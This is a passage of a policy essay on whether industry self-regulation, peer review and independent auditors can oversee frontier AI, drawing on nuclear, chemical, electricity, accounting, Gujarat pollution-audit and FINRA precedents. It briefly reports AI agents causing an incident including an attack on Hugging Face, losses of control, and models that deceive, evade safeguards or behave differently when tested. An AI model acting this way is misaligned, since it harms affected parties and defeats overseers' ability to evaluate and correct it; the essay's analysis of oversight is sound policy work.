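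They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and calculated:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than expected for its size and products. It counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

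Companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and in one of the two statistical models they improved more slowly. The other model showed no significant difference, but it compared each company only with itself over time, so it relied on the few that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about claiming that membership made companies worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

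Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry during those years, so a typical member could still truthfully report a large reduction. Without data on non-members, a reader might have credited the programme with that reduction.

In a second study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address the problem that companies choose whether to join. They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on a particular plant's pollution. One candidate was conditions at the company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more willing to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emitted.

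They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the plants studied was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel three to four years of that decline.

This figure depends on the assumption about other plants. If the company responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the result to the programme. If it instead used the same cleaner techniques at both plants, the method would make the programme look better than it was. An earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found an increase in only some of its calculations, so the evidence that the programme brought no benefit is stronger than the evidence that it did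 harm.

King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme can make pollution worse by acting as a smoke screen for its members. If campaigners and regulators cannot tell members apart, a dirty company gains respectability by joining and then has less reason to clean up. After an accident, it can also claim to have followed accepted practice. This resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman found among employers, except that here the companies themselves wrote the rules they were only nominally following.

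### Adding outside certification

The association changed the programme after these criticisms. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to a defence of Responsible Care in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that every member had to obtain independent certification from 2005. Both pollution studies end before 2005, so their poor results apply to a version of the programme in which companies checked their own compliance.

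Certification should make it harder for companies to join in name only, because an outsider now checks for evidence of the work. But a certifier of management systems may confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste without checking whether its waste has fallen, and the company usually pays the certifier. An improvement after 2005 would not prove that certification had worked, because the industry's security rules and public expectations were changing in the same period. A stricter programme might also drive out the worst members, which would improve the average without making any plant cleaner.

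King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. On that view, Responsible Care's certifiers filled one gap, but the programme still lacked the backing INPO had from a regulator able to close a plant that failed.

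### Electricity standards before and after the 2003 blackout

Power companies have an even stronger reason to care about one another's conduct, because a fault in one company's lines can cut off another's customers within minutes. For decades, American power companies relied on voluntary reliability standards from their own association, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. In August 2003, a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada.

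Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made reliability standards compulsory but did not ask officials to write them. Christopher Covino writes in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, that the association drafts and enforces the standards, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can ask for new ones. The standards now cover hazards from cyberattacks to magnetic storms.

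Of these cases, electricity comes closest to separating the effect of enforcement from the effect of who writes the rules. Much the same industry body wrote the standards before and after 2005, and the main change was that companies now had to obey them. Congress evidently concluded that the industry's technical knowledge was worth keeping but that its voluntary system was not enough. It is much harder to establish whether enforcement prevented blackouts, because large ones are rare and companies might have spent more on reliability after 2003 anyway.

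Covino recommends a similar arrangement for AI, but concedes that the electricity industry's self-regulation developed over decades. By 2005 the association had standards, staff and experience that Congress could build on. The companies preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start with much less.

### Random inspections and self-policing pledges

None of these histories can show what government inspection adds, because nobody chose at random which plants to inspect. Suppose a factory averages five injuries a year, and inspectors visit because it had nine in an unlucky year. If injuries return to five the next year, the visit will appear to have cut them by 44 per cent even if it had no effect.

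Levine, Toffel and Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's workplace safety agency had picked some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection at random. The researchers compared these with similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces later had fewer injuries, and the study found no sign that inspections led to job losses.

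This is stronger causal evidence than any available on INPO or Responsible Care, and it shows that inspectors with legal powers can improve safety in places that had not just had an accident. However, the study did not compare government inspectors with peers. Inspecting AI is also different, because an inspector can spot an unguarded saw at once but may need weeks to find out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

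In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government that they would look for their own violations and report them. Plants were more likely to keep this promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

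The first two findings may be compatible even though surveillance and threats both come from the regulator. A company threatened with punishment may promise whatever makes the threat go away, while a company that volunteers is more likely to mean it. Regular inspection would then give the volunteer's managers a reason to keep the work going after their enthusiasm fades. Because the plants chose whether to make promises, the study is less conclusive about causes than the randomised one. But its results fit the nuclear case, where the companies set up INPO themselves and government inspectors remained at every plant.

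### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

Frontier developers resemble nuclear operators most in that there are only a few of them. They also have some reason to fear one another's accidents. Australia's proposed duties, for example, would cover every frontier developer, although the incident that preceded them involved only OpenAI's agents.

AI developers share less risk than nuclear operators do, though. California sued only OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and a customer alarmed by one company's model can switch to another's. King and Lenox report that Rees thought INPO benefited from government regulation that reduced competition between power companies. A nuclear operator could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without losing sales, but an AI developer that helped a rival pass its safety tests might help it launch first.

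Competition also makes it difficult to use rivals' staff as inspectors. When the oil spill commission considered an INPO for oil, the head of the American offshore drilling regulator warned that companies might not want competitors to see their confidential technology. Frontier AI developers have at least as much to protect. Accounting firms have long reviewed one another's work despite competing for clients. Independent evaluators embedded in a company's offices avoid some of the problem, but they don't take what they learn back to a laboratory of their own, which was one of the main ways INPO spread good practice.

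AI also changes faster than nuclear power. Nuclear inspectors visited every two years, and their findings stayed useful for some time because the sites were fixed and used a small number of known designs. A frontier developer may release several models in two years and use others only internally. An AI institute would need people on site almost continuously, more like the NRC's resident inspectors than INPO's visiting teams.

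The largest gap is that no one can reliably stop a developer that fails. American nuclear operators needed a licence and geneticists needed grants, but frontier developers need no licence in the United States and raise most of their money privately. SB 53's penalties are small compared with the value of a launch. The oil spill commission described two voluntary schemes in which the government had similarly left companies to regulate themselves. Investment banks assessed their own risks from 2004 under a programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission's chairman called "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008. Power companies managed their own coal ash under a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

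The power to close plants means that an expert body's warnings can eventually lead to consequences managers cannot ignore, although the 27 months at Peach Bottom show that action can be slow. An insurer might put some of the same pressure on AI developers, but only if they needed its cover and it had access to evaluators' findings.

Short and Toffel's results also raise doubts about the timing of developers' promises. Six companies signed the White House accord after a series of incidents and amid calls for regulation, which is closer to promising under pressure than to founding an institute on their own initiative. The accord's independent auditors could partly compensate by monitoring the companies closely and regularly.

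AI also lacks anything like the emissions data that exposed Responsible Care. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because it relied on compulsory public reporting by both members and non-members. The incident reports that SB 53 requires are a start. But King and Lenox also noted that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. Similarly, a developer that reports fewer losses of control than OpenAI could have safer agents or could be monitoring them less closely, and only someone with access to both companies' test logs could tell which.

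## Can auditors and evaluators be trusted to police one another?

An outside evaluator who can read a developer's test logs may discover what the developer's published incident reports leave out. But the developer usually chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see and often pays it, so the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Other auditors can help correct this if they have nothing to gain from leniency. In an experiment on factory pollution in India, auditors became much more honest after the factories lost the power to choose and pay them and engineering colleges began to repeat some of their measurements. AI evaluators have started to write independence standards for themselves, but they still work mostly on terms they negotiate with each developer.

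### When the tested company chooses the tester

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer. It has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the client if it reports that a model is safe, but a 60 per cent chance if it reports a dangerous flaw. Reporting a flaw honestly therefore costs the evaluator $600,000 in expected income. If a false report has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, honesty is more profitable only if discovery would cost the evaluator more than $12 million. If the chance is 20 per cent, that threshold falls to $3 million.

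Many evaluators would report the flaw anyway, because they care about safety or about their standing among colleagues. But a developer can shop around for a lenient evaluator. If nine in ten are strict, it only needs to find the tenth, which will then win more work than the others.

Some evidence of this problem comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team did. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid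 by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Neither result proves that anyone lied, since people can be biased towards a client without noticing.

### Accounting before and after Enron

American companies choose and pay the accounting firms that audit them. Before 2002, the profession relied on the large firms to review one another's work. A reviewer from a rival firm understands the job and might be glad to find fault, but all the firms lose if the public stops trusting audits, and a harsh reviewer may expect harsh treatment in return.

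The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not survive the scandal. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites this case to show that auditors have a strong reason to protect their reputation, since a single fraud can destroy them. However, Andersen had the same reason and still signed off on Enron's books. The partners who handle an important client may think discovery is unlikely, or may expect to have moved on before it happens.

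Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which placed the auditors of public companies under a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private non-profit, but it decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. Federal law had never given the profession's own reviewers such powers.

After the reform, companies still paid their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors. In the invented example, a public inspector makes discovery more likely and more expensive for the evaluator, but the evaluator still gives up $600,000 when it reports the flaw.

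Audits could have improved after 2002 for reasons other than public inspection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, so auditors had less business to lose by displeasing a client. A simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 would therefore not show whether public inspectors do better than peer reviewers.

### The Gujarat experiment

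The Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the state pollution board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

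Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they randomly assigned about half the plants to this system, while the rest kept the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
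| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 per cent of them |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

The colleges visited unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew a visit was possible but not which plants the colleges would choose. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

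Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also visited some plants under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Of the auditors' particulate readings, 73 per cent were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed that a plant had complied.

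Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to around 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new terms, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also became cleaner. Several months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced the average. Limiting the effect of the most extreme readings reduced the estimated difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

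Pollution fell mainly at plants that had been emitting far more than the legal limits allowed, so compliance with those limits hardly improved. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Accurate audits might have reduced pollution much less in a state that never acted on them.

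Because the researchers introduced the reforms together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the reforms depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, for example, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will attract business even if inspectors sometimes catch it.

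The colleges were certified auditors, so in a sense auditors were policing one another. Unlike rival accounting firms, though, the colleges worked in a separate part of the market. They could never audit the plants in the study and did not depend on them for business, and they sent their results to people outside the audit firms. Peer review may work much better under these conditions than among firms that compete for the same clients and share an interest in looking reliable.

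### Who pays AI evaluators and lets them in?

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund evaluators of frontier AI, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some evaluators avoid taking developers' cash. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits, accepts credits for using developers' models but no money from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). The Decoder reports that AVERI's $7.5 million in funding came partly from AI company employees. METR has also received computing credits and non-public access to models from developers, according to an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

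Refusing payment from developers removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. An evaluator that specialises in frontier models needs access to new ones, and developers can decline to provide it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this puts evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their access. Even a charity with no paying clients could soften a report to keep its place in the testing schedule.

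The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". The developer will often decide when they are appropriate. In Gujarat, by contrast, the law required an audit, although about three in ten of the study's plants submitted none in a typical year. Some disputed that the rule applied to them, and others had closed.

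Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund and that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together. The fund resembles the central payment in Gujarat. But if each developer could still pick its evaluator, or if the developers' forum controlled the fund, evaluators would have much the same reason to please developers.

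Random assignment would be harder for AI because the field is so small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety testing. These organisations also specialise, for example SecureBio in biological risks and Apollo Research in deception. A public body could still choose at random from the two or three organisations qualified for each kind of test, which would at least stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

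Repeating an AI evaluation is also less conclusive than taking a second water sample. The same input can produce different outputs, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, so two honest teams may get different results. The hypothetical rule delays a release if a model breaks into a practice network in more than two of fifty attempts. A model that succeeds 4 per cent of the time would fail this test about 32 per cent of the time. Two teams testing it independently would reach opposite verdicts in about 44 per cent of cases, even if both did everything properly.

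A second team would need to examine the first team's methods, including the tools it gave the model and how hard it tried to bring out dangerous behaviour. It would also need to run many more attempts, much as Gujarat's formula for accuracy pay averaged errors over several pollutants so that one odd reading would not decide an auditor's pay.

### The evaluators' own standards

In December 2025, eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on standards. They included METR, AVERI, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, a research organisation that studies models' internal workings. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, covers independence, access and the terms of contracts between evaluators and developers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the standard requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and bars payment that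 depends on the result. Staff of several founding members helped write the paper, so it is not a neutral review of the standard.

Like other peer standards, AEF-1 is not legally binding. Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it does not remove the conflict. A rule against paying for good results prevents the crudest form of influence, but evaluators can still hope for further work, and that hope caused much of the trouble in Gujarat.

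*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, recommending that lead auditors own no shares in a company they audit and that people moving between auditors and developers wait before working on the other side. It also recommends that auditors avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, a common warning level is 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees coming from a single client. If every client paid the same, an AI auditor would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 per cent and eleven to stay under 10. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it, so the paper suggests that AI might need a higher threshold.

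Strict rules would also exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Former employees often hold private-company shares that they cannot easily sell quickly. The paper suggests letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions under another organisation's lead auditor. This keeps their knowledge available, but the lead auditor must know enough to notice when a subcontractor has been too lenient with a former employer.

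The paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to enforce such standards, modelled on the accounting oversight board. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would need to be cautious about what it certified because, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the science is too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. The body could check that an evaluator followed its methods honestly, even when nobody knows whether those methods are good enough.

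### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host in September 2026 could compare a company's safety report with the records behind it, interview the engineers who ran the tests and look at models the company uses only internally. They might notice that a team had four days for a test that should have taken ten. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that thorough auditors should also see incident reports, meeting minutes and records of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal a large model the company had not mentioned.

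Working closely with a company may make it harder for evaluators to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to be impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers every day may come to share their view of which risks matter. An AI developer that invites evaluators in can presumably also ask them to leave, whereas resident nuclear inspectors have the backing of a regulator.

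Much will depend on the terms for publication, which are disputed. Some secrecy is reasonable, but a company with a veto over the whole report could suppress a bad result. An agreement could let the company remove sensitive details while guaranteeing the evaluator's right to publish an overall conclusion and to say how much the company removed. METR did something similar when it read an unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

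An evaluator also needs a way to respond when a company withholds records. Financial auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one if they can't get enough evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors likewise draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This would discourage developers from withholding records, provided that someone outside the company can read the conclusion.

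### California's register of auditors

California has turned some of these independence rules into law. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, together with a companion law on verification organisations. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would probably include an audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53, but might not include a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, if the test examines only the model.

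Registered auditors must publish a description of their methods, with trade secrets removed, and follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. AEF-1 might eventually count as one. Auditors must describe the limits of the audit in their reports, including any gaps in their access, and sign a statement that the audit followed the law. In financial auditing, requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

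The law bars auditors from checking their own work or auditing a company in which they have a financial interest that would impair their independence. But it expressly allows the audited company to pay a reasonable fee, and it does not stop the company from choosing the auditor, so the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat remains.

Legislators also weakened a rule about changing jobs. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for twelve months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. People who move from a company to an auditor must wait twelve months before auditing work for which they had significant responsibility at the company. A long ban on moving to developers might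 have discouraged some of the few qualified people from becoming auditors.

A California state agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer cases to the attorney general. Auditors may not punish employees who report misconduct. But the law doesn't provide for routine checks of auditors' work, and auditors need not give their reports to anyone but the company they audited. Outsiders who never see a report will have little basis for a complaint. New York City's experience with complaint-based enforcement of its hiring-software law suggests that California's agency may hear about few problems.

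In California, licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules for AI auditors by following their own profession's code and standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them. Other AI auditors are subject to rules written by legislators.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber argued that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging auditors' quality, so a register could lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust. This is a fair concern, because customers may take a registration number as a sign of quality even though the law requires the state to say that it endorses no one. But waiting for settled standards would leave companies free to hire unregistered auditors. Evaluators have a little over two years to develop better standards before the 2029 start date.

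### Making insurers carry the risk

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to plans, including the FRONTIER Act, in which developers would typically choose and pay licensed verifiers. A verifier could wrongly call a developer safe and still keep a happy client. The paper proposes making developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that made the same mistake might have to pay for the damage.

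An insurer could charge careful developers lower premiums, as the American nuclear industry's mutual insurer did for well-run plants, and refuse to cover a company that denied evaluators access. The insurer might hire the same evaluators who now work for developers, but they would then win repeat business by judging risk accurately.

This works best for losses that are frequent enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to pay. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A test that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected damage but save the insurer just $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

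Insurers also have little experience with the worst AI accidents, so they may largely guess at premiums. Because these accidents are rare, a careless insurer could undercut its rivals and look successful for years before one happened. A developer might then shop for a lenient insurer as it would for a lenient auditor, although the insurer would at least have some of its own money at risk.

Liability insurance also depends on liability law. An insurer pays for an accident only if the developer is liable, so harms that victims cannot trace to a particular model would hardly affect premiums. Some insurers have asked for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle those requests quickly. If cover were compulsory and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban, and if only one or two would, they would effectively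 decide which models could reach the market.

Governments could limit these problems by requiring high minimum cover, sharing the largest losses with insurers, or keeping public inspectors for dangers that no policy can cover. Insurers might be most useful for losses like the break-in at Hugging Face, where there is an identifiable victim, damage that someone can estimate and a developer able to pay.

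## Can standards written by peers be given the force of law?

Governments often give legal force to standards written by private experts. In California, garages that service car air conditioning must own equipment that meets a standard from the Society of Automotive Engineers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) cites this rule as one of many cases of states borrowing private standards. A legislature can also make companies join a private regulator, license private inspectors, or impose a general duty and accept compliance with an expert code as one way of meeting it. Each of these approaches has been proposed or adopted for AI. They differ mainly in who can overrule the experts and in what a company loses by refusing to take part.

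### Why a self-regulator enforces too little

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) modelled a self-regulatory organisation that investigates brokers for cheating their customers. The organisation chooses how often to investigate and how heavily to punish so as to make its members as well off as possible. When investigations are rare, customers have to leave brokers a larger profit to make honesty worthwhile. Even honest brokers therefore gain from lax enforcement, and the organisation investigates less than customers would choose.

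The result changes if the government can add investigations of its own. The organisation then becomes just strict enough to keep the government out. If e is the level of enforcement, a credible threat gives

e(alone) < e(threat) ≤ e(public)

Here e(alone) is what the organisation chooses when nobody else can intervene, e(threat) is what it chooses when the government might, and e(public) is what the customers would choose.

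In an invented AI example, the public wants a testing body to examine 80 per cent of new models thoroughly, but the body's members would prefer 30 per cent. Each percentage point of shortfall costs the public $10 million a year. If a government inspectorate that closed the gap would cost $200 million, the government will act only if the shortfall exceeds 20 points, so the body examines 60 per cent to avoid intervention. If the inspectorate would cost $600 million, the government has no reason to act even at 30 per cent, where the shortfall costs $500 million, so the body examines only 30 per cent.

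A regulator that never intervenes may therefore still affect what the industry does. In this example, political opposition to regulation has the same effect as a higher cost, because it makes intervention less likely and so puts less pressure on the members.

AI differs from broking in ways that could make self-regulation weaker or stronger than the model predicts. A cheated customer can take her money to another broker, but many potential victims of a dangerous AI system have never dealt with its developer, so developers have less commercial reason to protect them. But companies that expect to share the blame for one another's accidents, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island, have a reason to be strict that the model leaves out.

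### What makes FINRA's rules binding

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for most of the AI plans, is a private non-profit whose power comes from federal law. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and police their members. FINRA took on this role in 2007, when the existing association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Federal law bars almost all brokerage firms from dealing with the public unless they belong to such an association, so a firm can't escape FINRA's rules by resigning.

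Brokers have a large part in writing FINRA's rules, but a public authority can overrule them at every stage. FINRA must file proposed rules with the SEC, which generally publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change existing rules, inspect FINRA, and overturn its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to a federal court.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member. In its largest penalty, in 2021, it fined the trading company Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $13 million to customers. FINRA also registers individual brokers and can bar them from the industry, which makes it partly a professional regulator. The reported AI plans contain nothing similar for engineers.

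FINRA's record also includes serious failures. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its examiners had missed opportunities to pursue the frauds of Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. A government agency would not necessarily have done better, since the SEC had received detailed warnings about Madoff and also failed to stop him.

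American courts limit the power of private bodies. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because otherwise a private organisation could put a company out of business without the government's approval. An AI testing body with the power to keep a model off the market might face the same challenge. A government official could review each adverse verdict before it took effect, but the official would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether the verdict was sound.

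### From Hassabis's proposal to a Standards Authority

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July 2026, while he was still running Google DeepMind. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He proposed voluntary review first and then a compulsory test for the American market, so a peer standard would gain the force of law only after the tests had been shown to work.

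The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* reports that the body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, and would at first update its tests every quarter. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Eventually it would write hidden tests, so that developers could not train a model to pass them. The review would look for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

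Hassabis discussed the plan with nearly every major laboratory before publishing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point (Los Angeles Times, *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also endorsed it (Fortune, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum*, 2026). Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

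At first the government seemed likely to take part. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan three days after Hassabis published his. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan under review. But Stan reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

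The three companies had already been talking, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they were going ahead with it without government oversight.

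The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and certify independent auditors. 李 adds that it would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. This could be useful because the White House commitments of 2023 specified little. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources for all the testing that frontier models need, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

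| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Federal oversight, in a form still to be chosen | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary at first, then a passed review needed for US release | Undecided |
| Government's power over the rules | The SEC can reject or change them | Federal oversight, details not settled | None planned |
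| Testing or inspection | Inspects its members | Tests models | Supports outside testing, and might test models itself |
| Penalty for refusing | Loss of the right to do business with the public | Eventually, no US release | Not specified |

The authority would resemble FINRA in its relationship to the industry, but without the features that make FINRA's rules binding. A developer that disliked a rule could presumably leave. In the terms of DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the White House weakened the threat of intervention just as the companies began to design their own enforcement. California, the European Union and Australia still provide some threat of intervention, though only California and the European Union have laws in force.

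The authority was still a plan in early December 2026. The companies hoped to open it by the end of the year or early in 2027, but no reliable report of its opening had appeared by 4 December, so reports that treat it as a working institution are premature. Its leadership was still uncertain in September. The names under discussion included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a possible scientific adviser, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, but the working group had not approached everyone on its list.

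The White House accord may create demand for auditors before the authority can certify any. On 3 December, officials and the companies that signed the accord agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Unless the authority opens very quickly, each company will choose its first auditor without a common list of qualified ones and may be reluctant to replace that auditor later.

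### Making a promise binding by contract

Companies can also make a private standard enforceable without a new law by writing it into a contract. In 2013, Rana Plaza, a building that housed garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. European clothing retailers then signed an accord on factory safety that allowed an outside arbitrator to enforce their commitments. Clark and Hadfield report that union representatives sat on the accord's governing board and that someone from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, chaired it.

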